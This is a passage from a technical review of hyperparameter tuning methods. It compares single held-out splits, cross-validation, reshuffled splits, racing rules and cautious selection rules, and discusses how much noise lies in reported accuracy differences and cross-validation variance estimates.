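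These percentages exclude the roughly 38.5 percent of runs in which no leader improved on the first configuration's test performance by more than 0.001, or 0.1 accuracy points. Relative overtuning divides by this improvement, so it becomes unstable or undefined when the improvement is close to zero. The 10 percent is about 6 percent of all runs. The true share of harmful searches may be higher, because the excluded runs include any in which the first configuration was the best leader and tuning replaced it with a worse one.

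The results also differed widely between collections. FCNet, which covers neural networks on four regression datasets, showed almost no overtuning, although it had the longest searches. In two other collections, more than half of the runs showed some overtuning and more than 15 percent ended no better than they began. The pooled figures therefore depend on how many runs each collection contributed, and they don't predict what will happen on a new dataset.

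### A controlled comparison of four ways to score

To separate the causes, Schneider and colleagues analysed one of the seven collections in more detail. It comes from an earlier study that they had carried out with Thomas Nagler, and it varies four factors in every combination:

- **Learner:** elastic net (a linear model with a penalty on its weights), a neural network, and two methods that combine many decision trees, XGBoost and CatBoost.
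- **Metric:** accuracy, AUC or log loss.
- **Data for tuning:** 500, 1,000 or 5,000 examples.
- **Scoring scheme:** one 80/20 split, five repeated 80/20 splits, five-fold cross-validation, or five repeats of five-fold cross-validation.

The researchers ran each of the 144 combinations ten times on each of ten two-class datasets, for a total of 14,400 runs, each with 500 random configurations. They refit every configuration on all the tuning data and tested it on 5,000 separate examples.

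Schneider and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that starts from a reference case and adds a fixed amount for each change. The reference case is elastic net, accuracy, 500 examples and one 80/20 split. The table gives the estimates in percentage points.

| | Test regret | Validation-test gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 1.08 | 3.02 |
| Five repeated 80/20 splits | −0.54 | −1.73 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | −0.58 | −2.02 |
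| Five repeats of five-fold cross-validation | −0.74 | −2.83 |
| 1,000 examples | −0.54 | −1.28 |
| 5,000 examples | −1.03 | −2.56 |
| XGBoost | +0.41 | +1.15 |
| CatBoost | +0.68 | +2.06 |
| Neural network | +1.22 | +1.74 |
| AUC instead of accuracy | +1.15 | +2.15 |

Five-fold cross-validation leads to better settings than a single held-out split, lowering the regret by 0.58 points. It has a larger effect on how accurate the reported score is, lowering the gap by 2.02 points.

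The differences in regret between schemes are more reliable than the regrets themselves. The best test score among 500 configurations is partly luck because the test set is finite, which makes every regret look somewhat too large. But all four schemes chose from the same configurations, so this error is the same for each and cancels when one regret is subtracted from another. The 0.58 points are the average difference in test performance between the configurations that the two schemes chose.

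The model has no interactions, so each change has the same estimated effect whatever the other factors are. This can't be right everywhere. For elastic net with one split and 5,000 examples, the estimated regret is 1.08 − 1.03 = 0.05 points. Switching to five-fold cross-validation would lower the estimate by 0.58 points, to −0.53, but regret can't be negative. The 0.58 is an average over all learners, dataset sizes and metrics, including log loss, which isn't measured in percentage points. The benefit is probably larger for flexible learners on 500 examples and close to zero for elastic net on 5,000.

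Five repeated splits did almost as well as five-fold cross-validation. The estimates differ by 0.04 points, less than their standard error of 0.05. Both schemes train five models per configuration on 80 percent of the data. The only difference is that cross-validation scores every example once, while five random splits score about 67 percent at least once and some several times. Averaging several scores therefore seems to provide most of the benefit, and scoring every example seems to add little.

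The learner had a much stronger effect than the scoring scheme on whether any overtuning occurred. Five-fold cross-validation lowered the odds of overtuning by about a quarter compared with a single split, while switching from elastic net to CatBoost multiplied them by five. The estimated odds roughly doubled over the first 250 configurations tried and then hardly changed.

Stopping a search early doesn't reliably help either. Schneider and colleagues tested an automatic stopping rule with Bayesian optimisation and five-fold cross-validation. It lowered the odds of overtuning by about 40 percent, but the final configuration was worse on test data nearly as often as it was better. Some searches stopped before finding a good configuration.

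### Fewer folds for support vector machines

Wainer and Cawley (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Resampling Procedures for Optimising SVM Hyperparameters*, compared 15 scoring procedures on 121 datasets. They tuned the two hyper-parameters of a support vector machine on a grid of 110 configurations. They split each dataset in half, tuned and trained on one half, and measured the error on the other. They then swapped the halves and averaged the two errors. The main results cover the 112 smallest datasets. Most of these are small, and across all 121 datasets the median size of a half is about 340 examples.

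Wainer and Cawley compared each procedure with five-fold cross-validation. When they repeated five-fold cross-validation with different random folds, the average error changed by 0.31 points, so they treated any smaller difference as irrelevant. The next table shows how much each procedure's average error exceeded that of five-fold cross-validation. "20/80" means training on 20 percent of the data and scoring on 80 percent.

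| Procedure | Models per configuration | Excess error (points) | Tuning time relative to five folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 split | 1 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Two-fold cross-validation | 2 | −0.12 | 0.35 |
| Three-fold cross-validation | 3 | −0.31 | 0.54 |
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 10 | −0.20 | 2.39 |
| 20/20 split | 1 | 1.91 | 0.11 |
| 20/80 split | 1 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Five folds, training on one and scoring on four | 5 | 0.09 | 0.46 |

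The excess error of the 80/20 split is close to the 0.58 points that Schneider and colleagues estimated with different learners. On its own, the evidence is inconclusive, because the 95 percent confidence interval (−0.03 to 1.15 points) just includes zero. A rank-based test gave a p-value of 0.01, which rose to 0.14 after correction for the number of procedures compared.

The lower rows show how much the amount of scoring data matters. The 20/20 and 20/80 splits use equally small training samples, but scoring on four times as many examples cut the excess error from 1.91 to 0.74 points. Training on one fold and scoring on the other four, in rotation, cut it to 0.09. The candidates were poor models because each was trained on only a fifth of the data, but the scores still ranked them almost as well as ordinary five-fold cross-validation did. This agrees with Cawley and Talbot's earlier conclusion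 that low variance in a tuning score is at least as important as lack of bias.

It also explains why two folds did well. Each candidate trains on only half the data at a time, but every example contributes to its score. Two-fold cross-validation took hardly more time than the 80/20 split, because the training time of a support vector machine grows at least as fast as the square of the number of examples. Training two models on half the data therefore takes no more computation than training one on 80 percent. If training time grew in proportion to the data, two folds would take about 25 percent longer than the split.

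Wainer and Cawley recommend two-fold cross-validation for datasets with 1,000 or more examples and three-fold for smaller ones. They checked this on the nine largest datasets, with halves of about 5,500 to 65,000 examples. Two-fold and five-fold differed by less than 0.15 points on eight of them, but two-fold was 0.73 points worse on a chess dataset. Three-fold was within 0.2 points of five-fold on all nine. With other types of support vector machine, three-fold was also close to five-fold, but two-fold was 0.6 points worse in one case.

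Schneider and colleagues, by contrast, recommend repeating cross-validation when possible, but the extra gain they found from five repeats of five-fold cross-validation was only 0.15 points, which Wainer and Cawley would have called irrelevant. Wainer and Cawley's support vector machines also had just two hyper-parameters. Neither result justifies many repetitions when the researcher could use the time for something else, such as trying more configurations.

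### Automated machine learning

Automated machine learning involves a much larger search, because it also chooses the learner and the preprocessing. In *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn searched over 17 classifiers, several ways of scaling the data, and other steps. They ran 250-step searches on 64 datasets with both random search and Bayesian optimisation, repeating each search 100 times.

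The clearest comparison between a single split and cross-validation comes from Schröder and colleagues' experiment on adult, a census dataset. They fitted models to 1,000 examples, scored them on 500 and left about 47,000 for testing. After 250 steps of Bayesian optimisation, the validation-test gap averaged 2.2 points with the single split and 1.3 points with ten-fold cross-validation. Across 29 two-class datasets, the gap with a single split averaged 3.3 points. The gap with ten-fold cross-validation averaged 1.8 points, but they tested it on only four datasets, so comparing the two averages would be misleading.

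These figures describe how trustworthy the score is, and the study doesn't report how much accuracy was lost through wrong choices. Schröder and colleagues did find that the configuration selected on the adult dataset was worse than the best one tried. They also varied the number of scoring examples from 100 to 10,000 while keeping 1,000 for training. Larger scoring sets gave better and more stable test accuracy, which supports the view that noisy scores caused some bad choices.

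The tuning scores were too high for two reasons. The first affects any search: the configuration with the highest score is likely to have got there partly by luck. The second affects only searches that use earlier scores to decide what to try next, as Bayesian optimisation does. If a configuration gets a lucky score, the search tries similar ones, which tend to classify the same examples correctly and so also score too high. On the adult dataset, the scores of newly proposed configurations were almost exactly right on average at the start of the search. By the end, they were about 0.8 points too high with a single split and 0.5 points too high with ten-fold cross-validation. Random search showed no such trend.

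A larger scoring set reduced the first source more than the second. With 100 scoring examples, the gap after Bayesian optimisation was 1.1 times the gap after random search, and with 5,000 it was 3.3 times as large. Even so, Bayesian optimisation found configurations with better test accuracy. Schneider and colleagues similarly found that HEBO, a Bayesian method, had about 0.2 points less regret than random search, measured by AUC. A researcher who compared the two searches by their gaps would therefore prefer random search, although it performed worse.

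### When does the difference disappear?

The amount of data has the most consistent effect. *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* compares five-fold cross-validation with a fixed 80/20 split on two medical tasks, detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays and recognising malignant or premalignant skin lesions. Both methods tested 50 configurations and refit the best one on all the images. The table shows the benefit of cross-validation in AUC for a ResNet-18 network. The gap is the absolute difference between the tuning score and the test score.

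| Images for tuning | X-rays: reduction in gap | X-rays: gain on test data | Skin lesions: reduction in gap | Skin lesions: gain on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.116 | 0.051 | 0.109 | 0.007 |
| 300 | 0.030 | 0.012 | 0.041 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| 3,000 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.003 |

With 100 images, cross-validation made the tuning score far more accurate on both tasks, but it clearly improved the chosen model only on the X-rays. The 95 percent confidence interval for that gain is wide, from 0.014 to 0.088. With 3,000 images, cross-validation improved the score on test data by 0.003 or less on both tasks and took about five times as much training.

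The total number of examples can be misleading when there are many classes. The same study picked configurations by AUC on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Cross-validation beat the fixed split by 0.3 points of accuracy with 2,000 images and by 0.5 points with 10,000. These differences are small, but they didn't shrink as the sample grew, and even the largest sample had only 50 images per class.

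On a large enough dataset, cross-validation can improve little on the settings chosen with a single held-out split. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 30 random configurations of each of eight image networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photos. The configuration chosen on a single validation set was on average 0.08 to 0.18 points less accurate on the test set than the one with the highest test accuracy. On RTE, a language task with fewer than 2,800 examples, the gap was 1.3 to 2.8 points. Because the highest test score is partly due to luck, both ranges are generous upper limits on what a better way of choosing among the same 30 configurations could have gained.

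Simple learners also have less to gain from cross-validation. In the controlled comparison, elastic net had the lowest regret and the neural network the highest. The number of hyper-parameters is one plausible reason, since Cawley and Talbot's kernel with many hyper-parameters often did worse than the simple one. But the four learners also differ in other ways. For example, random starting weights add noise to a neural network's scores.

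Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025) found a larger difference on tabular data in *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality*. They tuned each learner over 100 configurations on TabZilla, a benchmark of 36 datasets chosen to be difficult. Switching from one split to five-fold cross-validation lowered the average log loss from 0.36 to 0.34 for XGBoost and from 0.40 to 0.34 for a simple neural network. The improvement was larger on small datasets, though the neural network also gained on many large ones. However, the cross-validated version averaged the predictions of all five fold models, which usually improves predictions even if the models all use the same configuration. An unknown part of the gain therefore comes from averaging rather than better tuning.

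The metric used for tuning also matters. Accuracy changes only when a prediction switches from one class to another, so a filter that gives a spam email a 51 percent probability of being spam scores the same on that email as one that gives it 99 percent. Log loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct class, so it changes whenever that probability does. For that email, the two filters would have log losses of 0.67 and 0.01. Each example therefore gives more information about the difference between two configurations.

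In the controlled comparison, runs tuned by log loss were slightly more likely to show some overtuning than runs tuned by accuracy, with odds about 1.25 times as high. But when overtuning occurred, its relative size was less than half as large with log loss. The higher frequency may only reflect ties in accuracy on small splits, which make the best setting found so far change less often. Two of the other collections, which contain neural networks, also showed less overtuning with log loss than with accuracy.

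AUC isn't a safe substitute, although, like log loss, it uses more than the predicted class. The estimated regret was 1.15 points higher for AUC than for accuracy. A researcher who reports accuracy can still tune by log loss, but the best configuration may differ between the two metrics. A model that is right slightly more often can have a worse log loss if it gives very high probabilities to its wrong predictions. Tuning by log loss therefore makes the choice less noisy but risks optimising something slightly different from the reported result.

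## Can better tuning be had without the cost of full cross-validation?

Tuning can often be improved with less computation than full cross-validation requires, although the gains depend on the metric and the learner. A researcher can draw a new held-out split for every configuration, start cross-validating each configuration and drop the weak ones early, or keep the scores as they are and choose the winner more cautiously. The simplest way to reduce computation is to use fewer folds. Baygin and colleagues consider three inner folds often adequate for ranking candidates, and going from five to three cuts the number of inner training runs by 40 percent.

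### A new split for every configuration

Researchers normally draw the tuning split once and score every configuration on it. With reshuffling, they draw a new split for each configuration, which doesn't change the number of trainings. The first configuration might train on a random 720 of the 900 emails and be scored on the other 180, and the second would train on a different random 720. Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, checked twelve tuning programs. Nine kept the split fixed, and the other three were unclear or inconsistent.

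Reshuffling looks like a bad idea at first, because it gives up most of the advantage of comparing configurations on the same emails. Nagler and colleagues worked out how much for large datasets. If a share α of the data is used for scoring, a single split has 1/α times the variance of cross-validation. Reshuffling leaves that variance unchanged but multiplies the covariance between two configurations' scores by α. With 80/20 splits, α is 0.2:

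| Scheme | Trainings per configuration | Variance of a score relative to cross-validation | Covariance left after reshuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 80/20 split | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| Five repeated 80/20 splits | 5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 5 | 1 | 100% |

Reshuffling the folds of a cross-validation changes almost nothing, because every example still contributes to every configuration's score exactly once.

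Reshuffling helps because similar configurations get similar errors on a fixed split. One unlucky draw can therefore make all the good configurations look weak and a group of worse ones look strong. Nagler and colleagues describe reshuffling as a hedge against this.

Suppose 100 configurations of the spam filter have a true accuracy of 88 percent and another 100 have 86 percent. Each score has a standard error of 3.5 points. In the extreme case where a fixed split gives every configuration in a group the same error, and the two groups' errors are independent, the worse group scores higher about 34 percent of the time. If every configuration has its own independent error, the top score comes from the worse group only about 17 percent of the time, because the better group has 100 chances of a large positive error on top of its higher true accuracy.

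The result reverses when good configurations are rare. With 10 good configurations and 190 worse ones, the independent errors from reshuffling lead to a worse one being selected about 80 percent of the time, while a fixed split still selects a worse one 34 percent of the time. Reshuffling also does harm if the two groups share most of their error on a fixed split, because the fixed split then shifts their scores together and preserves the ranking.

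Nagler and colleagues' theorem has the same structure. It bounds the expected test regret by

$$\sigma\sqrt{d}\,\big[\,8 + B(\tau) - A(\tau)\,\big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level, d the number of hyper-parameters, and $\tau^2$ the share of the covariance that remains. B reflects the risk that a poor configuration wins by luck, and A the chance that luck favours one close to the best. Reshuffling lowers $\tau$, which raises both. If accuracy falls off steeply around the best configuration and the noise is low, A is zero and reshuffling can't improve the bound. The constants come from a worst-case analysis (B contains a factor of 48), so the theorem identifies the conditions that matter but can't predict the outcome of a particular search.

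In their simulations with one hyper-parameter, reshuffling helped when the error curve was flat and the noise was only weakly correlated between configurations. It hurt when the noise was strongly correlated.

### What reshuffling achieved on real data

Nagler and colleagues then tested reshuffling in the large experiment behind Schneider and colleagues' controlled comparison. When they tuned by AUC, reshuffling a single split gave about the same average test performance as ordinary five-fold cross-validation, while training each configuration once instead of five times. Reshuffling helped less with five repeated splits and hardly changed the results of five-fold cross-validation, as the theory predicts.

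Reshuffling the splits also helped two Bayesian optimisers, HEBO and SMAC3. Their lead over random search shrank when all three used reshuffled splits.

Log loss was the exception, as tuning by it with reshuffled splits usually made the final model worse on small samples. The theory assumes that the loss doesn't react too strongly to small changes in the training data, and Nagler and colleagues note that this typically fails for highly sensitive losses. A few confident mistakes can also dominate the log loss of a small split, but with a fixed split, every configuration is at least evaluated on the same difficult examples.

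Schneider and colleagues reanalysed these runs in 2025. Across all metrics and scoring schemes, reshuffling slightly increased overtuning, raising its odds by about 4 percent and its relative size by about 5 percent. But when tuning used AUC on a single split, reshuffling lowered the odds by 23 percent and the relative size by 24 percent, and reduced test regret by 0.57 AUC points. Because the reanalysis uses the same data, it shows where reshuffling helps but isn't an independent replication.

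In the same setting, reshuffling increased the validation-test gap by 5.5 points. The validation scores no longer share most of their error, so the highest one depends more on luck. Reshuffling therefore produces a better model but a much less believable tuning score, which makes separate test data even more important.

Lévesque's doctoral thesis (2018) adds older evidence from tuning support vector machines on 118 datasets, a larger and more varied set. According to Schneider and colleagues, it found that reshuffling improved accuracy on new data, especially with a single split. The metric was classification error, so the benefit isn't limited to AUC. For log loss, a fixed split or cross-validation remains the safer choice.

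### Giving up on weak configurations

Cross-validation trains a hopeless configuration as many times as the winning one. Racing avoids some of this training by comparing configurations fold by fold and dropping those that fall too far behind. An early version, Hoeffding races, puts an interval around each configuration's estimated error and drops a configuration when the lower end of its interval is above the upper end of another's.

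*Fast Cross-Validation via Sequential Testing* (2012) points out that plain racing has to train at least one full model per configuration, so it can be at most k times as fast as k-fold cross-validation.

Bergman, Purucker and Hutter (2024), in *Don't Waste Your Time*, tested two simple rules for dropping a configuration before all its folds have been run. After each fold, they averaged the configuration's scores so far and compared the result with the best configuration already found. The aggressive rule drops the new configuration if its average is no higher than the best configuration's average over all folds. The forgiving rule drops it only if its average is no higher than the best configuration's lowest score on a single fold.

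Suppose the leading spam filter scored 84, 88, 90, 86 and 87 percent on its five folds, an average of 87. A new configuration scores 85 percent on the first fold. The aggressive rule drops it, even though it beat the leader on that fold, which seems to be a hard one. The forgiving rule continues because 85 is above 84. If the remaining scores are 89, 91, 87 and 88, the new configuration averages 88 percent and takes the lead.

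Bergman and colleagues ran random search for one hour per run on 36 datasets, tuning a neural network and a random forest with three, five or ten inner folds. The next table averages the results over both learners and all three fold counts. A rule failed on a dataset if it did not match the best validation score from full cross-validation within the hour.

| Rule | Speed in reaching that score | Datasets failed, out of 36 | Configurations tried |
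|---|---|---|---|
| Full cross-validation | 1 | – | 1,524 |
| Forgiving | 2.1 times as fast | 2 | 4,076 |
| Aggressive | 2.4 times as fast | 17 | 6,199 |

The speeds include only datasets on which the rule succeeded, which makes the aggressive rule look better than it is. It tried the most configurations but often discarded good ones. In about 40 percent of cases with the neural network, it would have evaluated only one fold of the best configuration found by full cross-validation before dropping it.

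Faster search didn't always produce a more accurate model. In the ten-fold comparison, the forgiving rule's better validation scores led to better test scores for the random forest but not for the neural network. Bergman and colleagues attribute this to overfitting that depends on the learner. Their speed-ups measure how quickly a search reaches a good validation score, so a researcher using a neural network may see no gain in reported accuracy.

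The effect of the rules also depends on the search method. With Bayesian optimisation, the forgiving rule still improved overall performance, though by less than with random search, and the aggressive rule did much worse than full cross-validation. The optimiser needs some score for each dropped configuration. For the neural network, recording dropped configurations as failures worked better than recording their average scores so far.

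### Statistical tests and fixed schedules

A statistical test can replace these rules of thumb, but five or ten folds give it few measurements. F-Race, a racing method, uses the Friedman test, which Bergman and colleagues rule out for this purpose because it needs more than six measurements.

Tsamardinos and colleagues avoid this problem by basing the test on predictions for individual examples. After each fold, they pool each configuration's predictions so far, resample them with the bootstrap, and drop the configurations that are significantly worse than the current best. After one fold of 180 emails, the test uses 180 predictions per configuration instead of a single fold average.

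In *Using Sequential Statistical Tests for Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning*, Buczak, Groll and colleagues (2021) use a test designed for data that arrive one at a time. After each training, either the test accepts one of the two hypotheses about the difference in error, or another training is run. The researcher sets the acceptable rate of each kind of wrong decision beforehand. The test assumes that the errors follow a log-normal distribution, which fitted well in many but not all of their preliminary experiments. On ten datasets, the method found settings about as good as those from ordinary random search, with noticeably fewer trainings.

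These tests differ from methods that stop once a configuration's own score has settled. *From Theory to Practice* (2024) presents one such method, e-fold cross-validation, which plans ten folds and stops when the standard deviation of the scores has fallen or stayed about the same twice in a row. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) explains that racing, by contrast, needs at least two candidates and stops when the comparison between them is settled, however imprecise the individual scores are. That is usually the more useful criterion for tuning, since there is no reason to measure a poor configuration precisely.

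A researcher can also fix the schedule in advance with successive halving, which scores many configurations on a small budget, keeps the better ones, and gives them a larger budget. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) describes using the number of folds as that budget. Extra folds reduce the noise in a configuration's score but, unlike extra passes over the training data, don't make its models more accurate.

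The same approach works without training, for choosing the prompts (instructions) given to a language model. *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection* (2024) uses the number of validation examples as the budget. The number needed to rank prompts reliably varies with the model and task and isn't known beforehand. The method therefore uses Hyperband, which runs several schedules, some of which test many prompts on few examples and others fewer prompts on more examples.

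### Choosing more cautiously

Under the one-standard-error rule, the researcher finds the best cross-validation score, computes its standard error, and chooses the simplest configuration whose score is within one standard error of the best. According to *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022), Breiman and colleagues used the rule for regression trees in 1984, where it made the selected trees more stable. The paper recommends a stronger penalty than the one that predicts best when the goal is a simple model or the recovery of the true one. Benchmarks usually reward only accuracy, which isn't the rule's main purpose.

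The rule also ignores the error that the configurations share. Suppose the best of several ridge penalties scores 87.5 percent on 900 emails and a stronger penalty scores 86.5 percent. The standard error of the best score is 1.1 points, so the rule selects the stronger penalty. But if the two filters disagree on only 5 percent of the emails, the standard error of the difference is about 0.75 points, which is smaller than the one-point gap.

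*Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026) reports this problem in nuclear physics, where the task was to decide how many resonances, or peaks, a dataset contains. The original rule found far too few, while a modified rule that accounts for the correlation came close to the true density of resonances. The modified rule's threshold was chosen because it gave a nearly unbiased density, so the result doesn't show that the same threshold would work elsewhere.

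Both versions require models that can be ordered from simple to complex. Ridge models can be ordered by their penalty, but there is no obvious way to order neural networks that differ in learning rate, width and dropout.

The researcher can also choose a configuration with a surrogate model, which needs no such order. Bayesian optimisation already fits a model that predicts a configuration's score from its hyper-parameter values. The researcher takes the configuration with the highest predicted score instead of the highest observed score. If a configuration scored 90 percent but its close neighbours all scored about 85, its predicted score will be well below 90. This requires no extra training of the classifier. Lévesque found that choosing by predicted score could improve accuracy further when combined with reshuffling. The combination makes sense because neighbours scored on a fixed split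 share the same luck, which averaging over them can't remove.

A second held-out set is the most direct way to check whether the top-scoring candidate won by luck. The researcher sets aside part of the training fold before the search, then picks the leading candidate that scores best on it. However, Lévesque found that this made the chosen models worse on new data. Schneider and colleagues attribute the loss to having less data for tuning. Reserving 90 of the 900 emails leaves 810 for fitting and tuning, and the final choice then depends on only 90.

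ML-Plan, an automated machine-learning system, searches on 70 percent of the training data and then re-evaluates the most promising candidates on all of it, so it doesn't permanently set any training data aside. According to Nagler and colleagues, its developers found this better than using ordinary cross-validation for both steps.

### Spending 500 trainings

Suppose a researcher can afford 500 trainings on the 900 emails, not counting the final refit. Three ways to spend them are:

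1. Score 500 random configurations on one fixed 80/20 split.
2. Score 100 random configurations by five-fold cross-validation.
3. Score 300 random configurations on the first of five folds, then score the best 50 on the other four folds and choose by the five-fold average. This takes 300 + 200 = 500 trainings.

Every model trains on 720 emails, so the plans differ only in the number of configurations and the noise in their scores. The table gives the expected true accuracy of the chosen configuration, in points above the average configuration. The assumptions are that true accuracies are normally distributed and that each score on 180 emails has independent noise of 1.5 points, after removing the error all configurations share. Averaging five folds then reduces the noise to about 0.67 points.

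| Standard deviation of true accuracies | 500 on one split | 100 on five folds | 300 on one fold, 50 on all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 points | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 points | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 3 points | 8.1 | 7.3 | 8.4 |

Five folds are better than one split when the configurations are nearly equal, because noise then decides most comparisons. When the configurations differ widely, even a noisy score is enough to identify a good one, so trying more of them is better. The racing schedule does best in all three rows because it uses one-fold scores only to remove weak candidates. In nearly one search in five in the top row, however, its first cut removes the configuration that would have had the highest five-fold average.

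Reshuffling would make the first plan worse here, lowering its gain in the middle row from 3.2 to about 2.5 points. The calculation assumes that chance errors in the scores are no more alike for similar configurations than for dissimilar ones, so it leaves out the problem that reshuffling reduces. In practice, similar configurations do share such errors, which also weakens the case for scoring hundreds of configurations on one fixed split.

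## How much of a reported accuracy difference is noise?

When a benchmark has about a thousand examples, a difference of one or two percentage points between two methods can easily be noise. Some of the noise comes from tuning, but the choice of training and test examples usually contributes more. Error bars in results tables often omit some of these sources, which makes differences look more certain than they are.

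### Five sources of noise

If a researcher repeated a whole experiment with new data and new random numbers, the reported accuracy would change for five reasons:

- Test examples: another 100 emails might be easier or harder to classify.
- Training sample: a model trained on other emails learns other weights.
- Tuning split: other tuning emails may favour another configuration.
- Search seed: a random search would try other configurations.
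- Weight initialisation: a neural network that starts from other random weights also ends with other weights.

Let $a_j$ be the true accuracy of the model from outer round j, which the researcher tests on m examples. The variance of the measured accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{acc}_j) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j(1-a_j)]}{m} + \mathrm{Var}(a_j).$$

The term divided by m is the noise from the test examples. $\mathrm{Var}(a_j)$ covers the other four sources, all of which change the model, so a larger test fold doesn't reduce it.

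Suppose a method has two configurations, with true accuracies of 80 and 76 percent. Tuning on a single held-out split selects the better one in 70 percent of outer folds, and tuning by inner cross-validation selects it in 90 percent. With the held-out split, the true accuracy then averages 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 76 = 78.8 percent, and its standard deviation from fold to fold is $4\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3}$, or 1.8 points. The next table compares the two tuning methods for outer test folds of 100 emails.

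| | Held-out split | Inner cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| Average true accuracy | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| Standard deviation due to tuning | 1.8 points | 1.2 points |
| Standard deviation due to the test emails | 4.1 points | 4.0 points |
| Standard deviation of a fold's measured accuracy | 4.5 points | 4.2 points |

The extra noise from tuning on a held-out split is hard to see in the fold scores, because most of their variation comes from the test emails. Averaging ten folds would reduce the tuning noise from 1.8 to about 0.6 points if the ten choices of configuration were independent. It would not recover the 0.8 points of accuracy lost because tuning on the held-out split leads to the worse configuration more often.

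Tuning noise matters more when the test set is large. With 10,000 emails in each test fold, the test noise falls to 0.4 points, well below the 1.8 points from tuning. Tuning noise also matters more if the researcher tunes once and reuses the configuration in all ten folds, because averaging over the folds then doesn't reduce the 1.8 points. The variation between folds doesn't reflect this noise, since every fold used the same configuration.

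### What "±" means in a results table

A results table might give an accuracy as 75.0 ± 4.3. The number after the "±" can be any of several quantities, and it is only interpretable if the paper names the one it used. For ten folds of 100 emails and an accuracy of 75 percent, three common choices give very different numbers:

| Quantity after the "±" | Calculation | Table entry |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation across folds | $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25/100}$ | 75.0 ± 4.3 |
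| Standard error of the ten-fold average | $4.3/\sqrt{10}$ | 75.0 ± 1.4 |
| Half-width of a 95 percent confidence interval | 1.96 × 1.4 | 75.0 ± 2.7 |

The standard deviation of 4.3 points describes how much accuracy typically varies between folds of 100 emails. Baygin and colleagues warn that it isn't automatically an uncertainty interval for the average. A 3-point lead can't be dismissed just because it is smaller than 4.3 points.

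The standard error and confidence interval in the table refer to the average, but they are calculated as if the ten folds were independent. They aren't, so the standard error is usually too small and the interval too narrow.

Some papers train a network several times on one fixed split and report the standard deviation over those runs. That number reflects only the randomness of training. It can be tiny even if the test set is so small that another test set of the same size would have given a clearly different accuracy.

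### Why the folds are not independent

Cross-validation uses each example both to test one model and to train the others. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, worked out what this does to the variance. With n examples in folds of m, the variance of the cross-validated error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sigma^2 + \frac{m-1}{n}\,\omega + \frac{n-m}{n}\,\gamma .$$

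Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the error on a single example, and $\omega$ is the covariance between the errors on two examples in the same fold, which depend on each other because the same model predicts both examples. The covariance between the errors on two examples in different folds is $\gamma$. These errors also depend on each other, because the two models share most of their training data and each is trained on the fold used to test the other.

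The usual standard error sets $\omega$ and $\gamma$ to zero. Even very small values matter because they apply to so many pairs of examples. With 1,000 emails in ten folds, a correlation of 0.001 between the errors on any two emails would double the variance, raising the standard error of the average from 1.4 to 1.9 points.

It would be natural to estimate $\omega$ and $\gamma$ from the data and add them in. Bengio and Grandvalet prove that no estimator based on the errors from one cross-validation can do this without bias for every possible distribution. The proof first shows that an unbiased estimator would have to be a weighted sum of squares and products of the errors. If $\mu$ is the average error, the expected value of such a sum has the form

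$$a(\sigma^2+\mu^2) + b(\omega+\mu^2) + c(\gamma+\mu^2).$$

To match the variance, the weights must be $a = 1/n$, $b = (m-1)/n$ and $c = (n-m)/n$, which add up to 1, but $\mu^2$ cancels only if they add up to 0. Repeating the cross-validation with new folds doesn't help, since the repetitions use the same data and so aren't independent.

The theorem rules out a perfect estimator, but an imperfect one can still be useful, and the size of the problem depends on the method. Bengio and Grandvalet simulated ten-fold cross-validation of a linear regression with 30 features. On well-behaved data, $\gamma$ contributed a large part of the variance in small samples, but $\sigma^2$ dominated in large ones, where all the training sets gave nearly the same model. With outliers in the data, $\gamma$ contributed about as much as $\sigma^2$ even with 20 examples per feature. Results therefore need the most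 caution when the method reacts strongly to small changes in the training data.

### Wider intervals

In one simulation, Bates and colleagues fitted a penalised logistic regression to 90 examples with 1,000 features, four of which affected the outcome. The usual intervals, designed to miss the true error 10 percent of the time, missed it 31 percent of the time. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended 10 percent.

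To get better intervals, Bates and colleagues use their own, tuning-free form of nested cross-validation, which checks an ordinary cross-validation against data it hasn't used:

1. Divide the data into ten folds and set one aside.
2. Run an ordinary cross-validation on the other nine and record the estimated error.
3. Train a model on all nine folds and record its error on the fold set aside.
4. Square the difference between the two errors.
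5. Subtract the variance that the error in step 3 has merely because the fold is small.
6. Do this for every fold and for many random divisions of the data, and average the results.

Step 5 is needed because the difference in step 4 contains two kinds of noise. Let $\hat E$ be the estimate from step 2, $\bar e$ the error from step 3, and E the true error of the model trained on nine folds. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat E - E)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat E - \bar e)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar e - E)^2\big].$$

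The left side is the typical squared error of cross-validation, which is what we want. We can estimate both terms on the right from the data. A small rescaling then accounts for the missing tenth fold.

The next table gives results for logistic regression, again with intervals meant to miss 10 percent of the time.

| Simulated data | Usual intervals miss | New intervals miss | Width relative to usual |
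|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples, 20 features, lowest possible error 33% | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
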